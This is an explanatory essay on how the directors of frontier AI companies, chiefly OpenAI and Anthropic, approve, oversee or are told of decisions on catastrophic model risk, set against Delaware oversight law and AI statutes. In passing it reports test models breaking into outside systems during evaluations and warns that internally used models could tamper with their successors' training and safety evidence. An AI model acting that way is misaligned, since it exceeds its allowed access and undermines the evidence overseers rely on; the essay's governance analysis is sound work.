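# Board approval of more capable AI: how the directors of frontier AI companies decide on catastrophic risk

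## What a board does and what it may be asked to approve

A board of directors holds the highest authority in running a company. It appoints the chief executive, sets the company's broad plans and answers for how others carry them out. Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. Their directors may also face a decision that most boards never do, which is whether to train, use or release a model that could help someone kill thousands of people, or that could do grave damage without anyone intending it.

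Frontier AI companies have published policies that list the abilities they consider dangerous enough to risk catastrophe and specify who decides what to do when a model acquires one. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive usually decides, and the directors monitor the decision or learn of it later. Anyone who has to design a board approval, or judge one from outside, needs to know when it changes what the company does and when it only records what the company would have done anyway.

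### Directors, management and committees

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* requires a company's business to be managed "by or under the direction of" its board, so directors may run the company themselves or delegate the work. In large companies, they almost always delegate it to the chief executive and other officers, together called management, who run the company day to day and answer to the board. Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide for general readers, lists long-term strategy and the hiring and firing of executives among the board's tasks. The chief executive often sits on the board too.

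Directors work part-time and learn most of what they know about the company from management. Delaware law protects a director who relies in good faith on reports from the company's officers, although Delaware Corporate Law says directors should read management's material critically. At a frontier developer, directors depend on management even for evidence of a model's dangers, because the staff who test it for dangerous abilities work for the executives who want to release it.

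A board acts by voting. Unless the company's rules require more, a majority of the directors is a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. On a board of nine, then, five directors can hold a meeting and three of them can bind the company. Directors can also act without meeting if all of them consent in writing.

A committee is one or more directors to whom the board hands part of its work. Delaware lets a committee use the board's powers, with a few exceptions such as changing the bylaws. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a committee of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's board. Management picks the members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group from among the company's leaders, and the group advises management, so it is not a board committee. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is also separate from the board, though its trustees elect a majority of the company's directors.

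### Approving, overseeing and being told

A company can involve its board in a decision by asking for its approval, submitting to its oversight or giving it notice. The three are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the directors do nothing.

When a decision requires board approval, management cannot go ahead until the directors have voted yes. Lawyers and company policies often call this a reserved decision. Under oversight, management decides and proceeds without a vote. The directors may ask for reports, raise objections or reverse the decision, but the plan goes forward if they stay silent. Under notification, management only tells the directors what it has decided, and the procedure does not require their response. They still keep their general power over the company, including the power to dismiss the chief executive.

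Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to notify its board of some decisions and to get its approval for others. Every three to six months the company publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of its models and gives its reasons for going ahead. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve the report and decide any development or deployment plans that follow from it. They then promptly share the decision and the report with the board and the LTBT. The board and the LTBT must approve the report themselves only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

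OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) provides for oversight. The chief executive or a designee makes all final decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The SSC can demand information and review those decisions, and the board can reverse them. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) described the committee as able to delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved, but the committee has to choose to use this power.

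A power to reverse a decision is weaker in practice than a power to approve one, because by the time directors use it, the company may have spent the money for a training run, or customers may have built products on the model. If the company has published the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), it cannot recall the copies. Oversight comes close to approval only when directors get the evidence before the company takes the step and have time to act on it. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic could require board sign-off before deploying any model above a certain level of capability. They thought this would be a relatively small burden on the company and make it meaningfully more accountable.

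### Thresholds and safety frameworks

Companies assign these roles in safety frameworks, which set out the dangers a company tests for, the safeguards it will apply and who decides. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. Sixteen companies promised to write one at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. By December 2025, twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The frameworks were voluntary at first, but California now requires large developers to publish one and comply with it.

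Most frameworks centre on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, defined in advance, at which the company says it will apply stronger safeguards or stop. Safeguards include training a model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring how people use it, limiting who has access, and protecting its weights from theft. Companies define thresholds by what a model can do because they can test for an ability before it has hurt anyone.

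OpenAI uses two levels: "High" for models that make existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and "Critical" for models that open a new route with no real precedent. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

For cyberattacks, a model reaches Critical if it can do either of two things. The first is to find, without human help, unknown flaws in many well-protected, important computer systems and write working attacks on them. The second is to take a broad goal from its user, then devise a new kind of attack on a well-defended target and carry it out from start to finish. OpenAI first put a model at this level on 1 September 2026, when it announced the finding for Astra in *Path to Astra* (2026).

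A High model needs security controls during development and adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model needs adequate safeguards during development too, even if the company never plans to release it. The 2025 framework adds that OpenAI should halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes judgement, because terms such as "many" and "hardened" are imprecise. The Safety Advisory Group makes that judgement from test scores and other evidence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal obligations, describes cases in which OpenAI treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule the possibility out. A less cautious group could conclude from the same results that the model had not crossed the threshold. If a board's role begins only once a model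 has crossed a threshold, whoever makes that finding also decides whether the board has a role.

### Absolute, residual and marginal risk

Frameworks and risk reports measure danger in several ways, and a director needs to know which measure a document uses. Absolute risk is the danger a company's models pose, regardless of what competitors are doing. Residual risk is the danger that remains after safeguards are in place. Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to the danger other companies' models already pose.

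Suppose a model without safeguards would have a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year, and refusals and monitoring reduce that to 1%. The 1% is the residual risk. It is also an absolute risk, because it doesn't take competitors into account. Anthropic uses "absolute" in this sense when it promises to analyse the "remaining absolute risk" after its mitigations. If attackers could do most of the same harm with a rival's model, releasing this one might raise the world's total risk by only 0.1 percentage points, which is its marginal risk. A director who sees only the marginal risk sees a number ten times smaller than the residual risk, even though the model and its safeguards are the same.

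The marginal argument can be sound, because if a danger exists whatever one company does, holding back may achieve little and may let a less careful developer take the lead. But every developer can make this argument, and each can be right that its own share of the risk is small while the total stays high. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

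### Five decisions

A threshold marks a level of ability. A company's capability boundary is the highest level of ability at which it has decided it may develop or deploy models with its current safeguards. A model can pass a threshold and remain inside the boundary if the company already has the safeguards for that level. Five decisions can expand the boundary: starting a large training run, continuing development past a threshold, deploying a model internally, releasing it to the public, and changing the threshold or the framework.

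Whoever approves a large training run has to decide before there is a finished model to test. Nobody knows exactly which abilities the training will produce, so the decision has to rest on forecasts and on the behaviour of smaller or earlier models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives an example from August 2026, when the company held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, while it gathered evidence from smaller runs.

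The decision to continue development past a threshold is easy to miss, because training continues even if nobody makes it. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting deployment in nine. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions for halting deployment but not development.

Internal deployment means that employees use the model for practical work, such as writing the company's code or running its experiments. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next.

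Public release then opens the model to the largest number of people, some of them hostile. Release can also involve several decisions, since a company may later let customers retrain the model or publish its weights. OpenAI's framework calls for a new assessment when such a change makes the earlier one outdated.

An AI model can do harm before its release, though many people think of release as the moment of danger. In 2026, while OpenAI was testing an unreleased model, the model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), Anthropic then found that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. If a board had reserved only the release decision, as it easily could, it would have had no say in whether those tests went ahead.

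Internal use also carries a slower danger. Anthropic warns that models used heavily inside AI companies could interfere with how their successors are trained and with the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. A board voting on a release might then be relying on unreliable evidence. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks of this kind than earlier ones. But when the company deploys such a model between reports, the next report reviews the decision after it has been made.

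Changing the framework can undo the other four decisions, because the framework determines when they arise. If a company raises a threshold, it has in effect approved every model that falls between the old threshold and the new one, even if none of them appears on the board's agenda.

A single policy rewrite can change several commitments at once, as Anthropic's did in February 2026. According to Williams and Freund, the company dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It also replaced two thresholds for automated AI research with one. The lower threshold had applied to a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, and reaching it would have obliged Anthropic to make a positive case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Anthropic dropped that obligation, and the remaining threshold sits about where the higher one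 did, at a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Anthropic redefined the threshold again in July 2026, saying it had been difficult to define in measurable terms.

A company can have good reasons for such changes. Thresholds written years before the models they describe will often be wrong. Williams and Freund disliked the February rewrite at first, but came to think it was better to be honest about constraints than to retain promises the company would not keep. They still thought that dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. OpenAI was also rewriting its framework in August 2026, as one of its models approached the Critical level.

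The two companies differ in who controls changes to their policies. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board must approve them after consulting the LTBT. Anthropic's directors therefore vote on the rules, though they rarely have to vote on decisions made under them. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation on changes to the Preparedness Framework and management makes the final decision, as they do for decisions about models. OpenAI presents material updates to its separate Frontier Governance Framework to the SSC "for oversight", but does not need the committee's consent to make them.

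## What the law requires of directors

Delaware law allows OpenAI's arrangement because it requires boards to make few decisions themselves. Chancellor William Allen listed the main ones in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996): mergers, changes in capital structure, fundamental changes in the business, and the appointment and pay of the chief executive. Training or releasing a dangerous model isn't on the list. A lawyer might argue that training or releasing a model that can attack well-defended systems without human help is a fundamental change in the business, but no court has ruled on this.

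Directors owe the company a duty of oversight. They must try in good faith to have a system that reports serious risks to them, and they must act on its warnings. That duty could lead a board to hear about catastrophic risk every quarter without ever giving the directors a vote on it.

### How courts built the duty of oversight

Allen headed the Delaware court that hears corporate disputes. Caremark, the company in the case, provided health care through ninety branches with about 7,000 employees. In 1994 a federal grand jury in Minnesota indicted it, alleging that a doctor had received more than $1.1 million to distribute a growth hormone drug that Caremark sold. Federal law forbids companies to pay for referrals of Medicare or Medicaid patients. The company pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in all. Its stockholders brought a derivative suit, in which stockholders sue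 on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. They accused the directors of failing to supervise the staff. The two sides settled, and Allen had to assess the strength of the claim to decide whether the settlement was fair.

The stockholders had to contend with a 1963 ruling in which the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors with no cause for suspicion need not run "a corporate system of espionage" to find wrongdoing. Allen read that ruling narrowly. He wrote that directors may assume their employees are honest, but that they can't supervise a company without timely information, so they must try to make sure that a system exists to provide it. They can decide how detailed the system should be, and they become liable only for a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, such as making no attempt to have a reporting system. Caremark's board had an ethics committee, an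 internal audit plan and an outside auditor's report that found no material weakness in the company's controls. Allen thought the claim against the board was extremely weak, and called the argument behind it "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff.

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted his approach ten years later in *Stone v. Ritter*. Employees of AmSouth, a bank, had failed to report suspicious transactions, and an investigation that began with a Ponzi scheme cost the bank $40 million in fines and $10 million in civil penalties, according to Case Briefs Co's *Stone v. Ritter*. The court held that directors can breach the duty by utterly failing to put any reporting system or controls in place, or by setting up a system and then consciously failing to monitor it or act on its warnings, according to Morris James' *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). In either case, the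 plaintiff must show that the directors knew they were not doing their duty, as Compliance Week reported. AmSouth's directors, who had a reporting system in place, won the case.

The court also classed the breach as one of loyalty. This matters because Delaware companies' charters commonly free directors from paying damages for carelessness. The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) points out that this protection does not cover disloyalty, so a director who knowingly leaves a company without oversight can be personally liable. But plaintiffs have to prove bad faith, which is much harder than proving negligence.

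### Ice cream and aircraft

For more than twenty years after Caremark, few of these suits survived a motion to dismiss. That changed with a case about Blue Bell, one of the largest ice cream makers in the United States. In 2015 listeria from its plants killed three people. The company recalled all its products, laid off over a third of its workers and ran so short of cash that it accepted an investment that diluted its stockholders.

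In *Marchand II v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court revived a stockholders' suit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker. A lower court had dismissed the suit because Blue Bell did have safety controls and the complaint was really that they hadn't worked. Leo Strine, writing for the Supreme Court, looked for oversight by the board itself and found none in the facts alleged. No committee oversaw food safety, the board had no process for discussing it, and no protocol required management to pass on safety reports. Managers received warnings during a crucial period, but the directors heard nothing important about them. Food safety was central to Blue Bell because the company made only ice cream and could survive only if customers trusted it to be safe to eat. Lawyers now call this kind of risk "mission critical". The company's nominal compliance with federal food rules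 did not help the directors, since managers could comply without telling the board anything.

In 2021 Delaware's Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Stockholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the directors did not regularly discuss it, and that they heard about it only when management chose to raise it. After the first crash, according to the complaint, the board accepted management's assurances and treated the matter largely as a public relations problem. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, an essay on the duty of oversight and self-improving AI, reads the decision as covering both kinds of breach: the board lacked adequate safety reporting when it authorised the aircraft, and it disregarded warnings once the aircraft was flying.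 The directors' insurers later paid $237.5 million to settle the claims against them.

Neither court found that the directors had breached their duty. At that stage a judge assumes the stockholders' allegations are true and decides only whether the suit can continue. But a suit that continues is expensive and embarrassing, and most boards would rather settle.

Most plaintiffs still lose, partly because the claim belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to pursue it. Stockholders can bypass the board only by showing that too many of its members could not decide impartially. The Blue Bell plaintiff had to show this for eight directors, and the lower court found it true of only seven. The Supreme Court added an eighth, a former finance chief who owed his career to the chief executive's family.

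Stockholders must also plead specific facts that suggest bad faith before they can question witnesses or obtain most internal emails, so they depend heavily on the minutes and board papers that Delaware lets them inspect. If those papers show that a committee met and received reports, the suit usually fails, no matter how poor the reports were.

### A board with no regular report on catastrophic risk

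Suppose a frontier developer has a capable safety team and a published safety framework, but its board receives no regular report on catastrophic risk and no committee is responsible for the subject. The directors learn of a worrying test result only if the chief executive decides to mention it. This is easy to imagine, since few boards of any kind have organised themselves to oversee AI. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Boards Need to Step Up on AI* cites a 2025 survey in which only 27% of boards had formally added AI governance to their committee charters.

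Under the reasoning in Blue Bell and Boeing, a board has failed to build a reporting system if it hears bad news only when an executive wants it to. Having a safety team is not enough, because Blue Bell also had people who knew about the contamination.

A court would first have to accept that catastrophic risk is mission critical for an AI company. The company's own framework would count against the directors, since it identifies ways the company's main product could kill thousands of people. A developer with many other businesses could not easily dispute this either. A Stanford Law School essay argues that a failure in an AI system that underlies every product endangers a company more than a failure in one product. But the essay concedes that no court has yet ruled this way and that nobody has brought a case. Marchand concerned immediate physical danger in an industry with an established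 regulator, and Delaware courts have not automatically extended it to software.

The plaintiff would also need to show a loss to the company. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, the lawsuits might ruin its developer, and stockholders could try to recover that money from the directors. If the epidemic was narrowly averted and the company lost nothing, the stockholders would have little to claim. Harm to outsiders counts only if it costs the company money through fines, lawsuits or lost business. The duty is therefore a weak check on risky decisions that haven't yet caused harm, which is when the public would most want a check.

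A board can also meet the duty with fairly little effort. It could assign the subject to a committee, schedule quarterly reports and require management to pass on certain findings at once. That would probably defeat a claim that it had no system, though the committee has to do some work. In a 2020 case about Kandi Technologies, which makes parts for electric vehicles, the audit committee had received years of warnings from auditors about the company's dealings with related parties and failed to act. The court did not accept the committee's mere existence as a defence.

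Directors can breach the duty by ignoring warnings that reach the board. The board of AmerisourceBergen, a drug distributor, saw years of warnings about an illegal business in repackaged cancer drugs, including a subpoena from the Department of Justice. The company later paid $885 million in penalties. For a frontier developer, a comparable warning might be a report that its models keep escaping their test environments.

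Officers have a similar duty within their own areas. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers must make a good-faith effort to gather information and report serious warnings to the board. A head of research who knew that monitoring had failed and kept it from the directors could therefore be liable even if the directors were not.

Developers increasingly use AI to monitor AI, so if the monitor misses a risk, there may be no warning for anyone to act on. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) notes that Delaware law has never made directors liable just because a system missed a risk. It argues that courts should instead examine the monitoring system and why it gave no warning. On this view, directors would be less likely to be held liable if they had asked what the monitor can't detect and who checks it.

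The rule on bad faith also creates a perverse incentive to keep directors uninformed. Stanford Law School says that a board has a bad-faith problem if it knew of a legal duty and ignored it, but not if its lawyers never told it about the duty. Keeping directors uninformed is still risky under Marchand, because a board that arranges to hear nothing about the company's central danger may be in breach for that reason alone.

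### Lawful risks and the business judgment rule

The duty of oversight does not reach most decisions to release a powerful AI model, because those decisions break no law. The duty mainly covers lawbreaking and dangers that are plainly central to the company. Courts have been very reluctant to apply it to ordinary business risk, even when the losses were enormous.

Citigroup's stockholders sued its directors after the bank lost heavily on subprime mortgages. They argued that the directors had failed to monitor the bank's risks despite public warnings of a housing bubble, but the Court of Chancery dismissed the claim in 2009. SolarWinds' stockholders sued its directors after hackers corrupted the company's software updates and used them to enter the networks of thousands of customers, including federal agencies. They lost in 2022 because they had not pleaded specific facts showing bad faith.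 If no statute forbids releasing a model with a 1% chance of catastrophe, a judge may see the release as closer to Citigroup's mortgage losses than to Blue Bell's listeria outbreak, although the possible deaths make it more like Blue Bell. Stanford's essay advises company lawyers to present the safety of self-improving AI to the board as a matter of compliance and safety, because a record that treats it as a business question makes a later claim harder to bring.

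When directors do vote on a risk, the business judgment rule usually protects them. Courts presume that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in what they honestly believed to be the company's interest. Unless a plaintiff overcomes that presumption, a court will not ask whether the decision was right. Allen wrote in Caremark that even if a judge thinks a decision "stupid" or "egregious", the directors are not liable if they reached it through a rational process or in a good-faith effort to serve the company.

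Directors can lose this protection through conflicts of interest or gross carelessness. In 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court denied it to the directors of Trans Union, who had approved the company's sale after two hours' consideration without knowing what the company was worth. A board that approved a Critical model based on one presentation might lose the protection too, although a clause in the company's charter would now probably spare the directors from paying damages for carelessness alone.

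Allen's reasons for the rule fit AI catastrophe badly. He argued that judges are poorly equipped to second-guess business decisions, and that diversified investors benefit when companies take risks because a gain on one stock can make up for a loss on another. The diversification argument works when the people who bear the loss are investors who chose the risk. People who die in an epidemic didn't choose it and can't offset their loss with gains elsewhere, and a rule designed to keep directors from being too timid with stockholders' money does not account for their losses.

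The rule also protects directors who delay a profitable release. If they have read the evidence and are honestly trying to serve the company, they are as safe from a lawsuit as directors who approve the release. A board that says it would like to stop but is legally obliged to maximise profit is usually mistaken about the law.

### What public benefit status adds

OpenAI's main operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company can give up profit for the public's sake, but they should be able to explain how this eventually helps stockholders. PBC directors can delay a model and give its possible harm to the public as their reason.

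Under Delaware's statute, directors of a public benefit corporation meet their duty to balance the interests of stockholders and the public if their decision is informed and disinterested, and if some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. A board that considered public safety and gave it little weight would probably meet this standard. The statute does not require the board to vote before the company trains or releases a model.

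Few people can sue the directors over the balance they strike. The statute gives members of the public no claim based on their interest in the public benefit. Stockholders can sue only if they hold, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. In a private company worth $500 billion, 2% is $10 billion of stock, and anyone holding that much probably wants the next model released. Many more stockholders could sue if the company went public. OpenAI reportedly plans to do so in 2027 or sooner, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that opposed the company's restructuring. The 2% rule applies only to suits about balancing, so a smaller stockholder can still bring an oversight claim.

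OpenAI's directors must follow a stricter rule than the one in the PBC statute. Under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, they may consider only the company's mission when they decide questions of safety and security.

### What the AI laws ask about internal governance

The business judgment rule does not protect directors who knowingly have their company break the law, even if breaking it would be profitable. AI statutes can therefore prohibit choices that Delaware law would otherwise leave to the board. So far they have done this mainly by requiring companies to write down their own rules and follow them.

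California legislated first, with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The law requires large developers to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework (California Legislature, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, digest) and to comply with the framework they publish. A large developer is one that trains models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and has annual revenue above $500 million.

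The framework that SB 53 requires must describe how the company institutes "internal governance practices" to make sure its staff follow the framework's processes (DLA Piper, 2025). It must also describe how the company reviews its safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy" a model or use it extensively inside the company (Mondaq, *California Enacts SB 53 Creating New Requirements for Developers*). SB 53 does not specify who must make that decision, so a company could comply by publishing a framework under which the chief executive decides alone.

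SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous channel through which certain employees can report dangers, and to share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. An executive accused in a report does not receive it. The reports are far from a full account of catastrophic risk, but they give directors information that was not written by management.

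A developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new version with its reasons. DLA Piper notes that the law doesn't define the term. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is not much to a company that spends billions on computing. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the regime "foundational but limited" and questions whether disclosure is enough for catastrophic risk. The law may affect directors more through Delaware corporate law, because once a company must comply with its framework, a board that knowingly approves a release in breach of that framework is approving a breach of the law.

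New York's RAISE Act now follows California's law closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish a framework that covers their internal governance and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Like California's law, the act requires companies to describe their process but lets them decide whether the board must approve. The state's attorney general will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

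The European Union comes closer to giving the board a role. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its Safety and Security chapter, signatories commit to define responsibilities for managing severe risks "across all levels of the organisation". One way to do this is to have a board committee or another suitable independent body oversee risk management, alongside duties for executives and staff. This body needs only an oversight role, so the company can still release a model without its vote.

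The AI Act's duties for these models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the possible fines for the largest developers far exceed those in California.

A company can satisfy the Code with a board that has little influence over the main decisions about its models. For EU purposes, OpenAI gives oversight of these risks to the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides its models in Europe. Those directors may be able to ask hard questions about a European release, but they seem unlikely to stop a training run that OpenAI's management in San Francisco has ordered.

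### The allegation over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it treated as High in cyber capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework then required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or undermining human control, and that the company had released the model without them.

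OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only when a model combined High cyber capability with the ability to work on its own over long periods. It said its tests had not shown this ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. It acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. In September, Not For Private Gain still described the violation as something "some have claimed" and reported no action by the state.

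The dispute was about the meaning of a sentence that OpenAI had written and could rewrite. SB 53 lets the company decide who settles such questions before a release, and at OpenAI management does. A board with real power to approve releases would have had to decide which reading it accepted and record why.

In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework and designated it as the framework that SB 53 requires. OpenAI (2026) said in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks and includes practices that go beyond the law. Not For Private Gain called the new document a "watered-down version" of the old one. The new framework lacks, for example, the old one's provision for halting development when a model reaches the Critical level. It also states that OpenAI "may" seek input from outside experts, but does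 not require the company to do so.

OpenAI would probably not violate SB 53 by breaking a promise that appears only in its Preparedness Framework, and directors who allowed it could defend the choice as a business judgment. OpenAI may well keep such promises anyway.

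## Choosing which decisions need the board's approval

Neither Delaware law nor the AI statutes require directors to vote on a dangerous model, so a company that wants such a vote has to write it into its own rules. In an early comparison of three companies' frameworks, METR found that all three expressed an intention to explore oversight by boards or third parties. Anthropic and OpenAI have since adopted different arrangements, and neither gives directors a vote on an ordinary release.

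### Five ways to involve the board

A company can inform its directors after it acts, have them approve the framework, refer exceptions to them, let them halt what management has approved, or require their vote for every threshold crossing. These options run roughly from the weakest form of oversight to the strongest, and a company can combine several of them.

Telling the board after a decision is the least burdensome option. Management, which knows the models best, can act the same day, and it is clear who made the decision. Telling the board still has some effect, because executives have to put their case in writing, and a director who has read that a risk is serious can no longer claim not to have known about it.

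Approving the framework suits directors because they work part-time. Before a particular model is finished and its launch date is close, they can decide how much risk the company will accept. They don't have to judge whether a particular set of test results is convincing. But someone else then applies the rules. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI and its critics interpreted the same sentence of the framework in opposite ways, and a board that had approved that sentence would still have had no say in which interpretation prevailed.

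A board can also leave ordinary cases to management and vote only when management wants to depart from the rules. Directors then spend their time where the company's case is likely to be weakest. Executives who would rather not face the board have a reason to stay within the rules, but also a reason to present a departure as an ordinary case. Unless someone outside management decides what counts as a departure, the board has to rely on executives to classify their own decisions honestly.

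A power to halt covers every decision without delaying any until directors use it. To use it, they must learn of a decision in time, take the initiative, and accept the blame if a rival releases first. Suppose eight directors split four to four on whether to release a model. The tie blocks the release if it needs their approval, but lets it go ahead if they only have the power to halt it.

If the board must vote each time a model crosses a threshold, management has to produce its evidence before it acts. OpenAI's framework tracks three kinds of ability (biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement), each with a High and a Critical level, so there are six thresholds to cross for the first time. A board could easily handle six votes over several years. But once one model has crossed a threshold, its successors will normally cross it too, so the company must also decide whether each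 of them needs a vote. If the board votes only on the first model, it accepts that level of danger for later models based on evidence about the first model and its safeguards, but voting on every model may put every flagship release on the board's agenda.

The best argument against such votes is that few directors can judge a biology evaluation, so they would rely on management's staff. This can also blur responsibility, because if the release goes badly, management can point to the board's approval and the board can point to management's advice. Directors who approved a model may also be slow to believe later warnings about it. A company can reduce these problems by having the chief executive decide first and take responsibility for getting the facts right. The board would then decide only whether the company should accept the remaining risk.

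Speed seems to me a weaker objection than companies might suppose.

 

Directors can meet by video at short notice, and preparing the tests and safeguards usually takes far longer than holding a meeting. Delay matters in an emergency, when a model has escaped or someone has found a way around its safeguards, but management then needs the freedom to stop. A rule can let management stop without a vote while still requiring one to go ahead. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it may pause development whenever it thinks fit, even if its policy doesn't require a pause.

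### Anthropic's procedure

Anthropic combines notice to the board with board approval of the rules and of one kind of exception. Version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 8 July 2026. Under this version, Anthropic's experts assess the risks and draft the Risk Report, and colleagues check it for weak methods and missing evidence. The company will usually consult trusted outsiders too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then receive the report and the comments and make their decision.

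The board and the LTBT learn of the decision, and receive the internal comments, after the two executives have made it. Those comments may be the most useful part for a director, because they can show that staff disagreed with the conclusion.

Both bodies must approve the report if marginal risk analysis "plays a major role" in a decision to move forward. Williams and Freund gave a good reason to single out that analysis. They warned that if Anthropic had kept its pause commitment and relied on its escape clause, it would have had an incentive to call the marginal increase in risk small even when it wasn't.

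The trustees ordinarily advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI risk, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. When the clause applies, they can also refuse a report that the directors have approved.

Whether the board and the trustees must vote depends on the kind of argument Anthropic makes, however large the danger. A report might put the chance of a catastrophe from the company's models at 1% a year. The two executives can approve that report themselves if Anthropic argues that the models' benefits justify the risk, but the board and the trustees must vote if it argues that rivals would create most of the danger anyway. A management team that wanted to avoid the vote would therefore write mainly about benefits.

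"Major role" is also vague. The policy has a lower threshold for requiring extra analysis, which applies when Anthropic finds the industry-wide risk high and relies even partly on a marginal argument. The report must then compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its rivals', explain how the comparison affected the assessment, and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Williams and Freund wrote in their summary of version 3.0 that the board and the trust must approve a report when the decision rests partly on marginal risk. Under version 3.4's wording, a report could rest partly on that argument, include all the extra analysis and still need no vote.

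The policy doesn't specify who decides when the role has become major. It leaves judgement calls about its interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people whose authority the clause limits. However, at least 200 employees see the unredacted report, and any of them could complain that the company should have held a vote.

The timing of the vote is also uncertain. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on their own schedule, and each covers models that are already public. When it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis, but the approval clause mentions only the Risk Report. Directors might therefore vote on the case for a model that customers have been using for weeks. The phrase "move forward" suggests that approval should come first, and a board could insist on that reading.

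The directors also hear every quarter about suspected breaches of the policy, and promptly if the company confirms one that involves a material safety risk. At least one director must receive any complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer. If a Risk Report covers a model past the threshold for automated research, either the board or the trust can trigger an external review by judging that the public version is significantly redacted.

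Anthropic's policy gives the board no stated part in the company's promises to delay. The company says it will hold back a highly capable model if it has a significant lead and can't make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It will also hold back if all its relevant competitors can make such arguments and its own protections fall short of theirs. Both promises depend on a judgment about competitors, which the policy doesn't assign to the directors.

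### How the Anthropic board's role changed

Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, involved the board more closely in testing. In the changelog for version 2.0, of October 2024, Anthropic explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for advance board approval to be practical. Staff would instead have to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold.

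Anthropic had already run into this problem. It disclosed that month that staff had replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy test, although on one reading the policy also required a formal update. The company believed the new test was better, and it may have been. But when a board approves a test in advance, it can know which result will count as dangerous before anyone has seen it. If the board instead approves a standard like "sufficiently far", it doesn't learn what the standard means until staff apply it.

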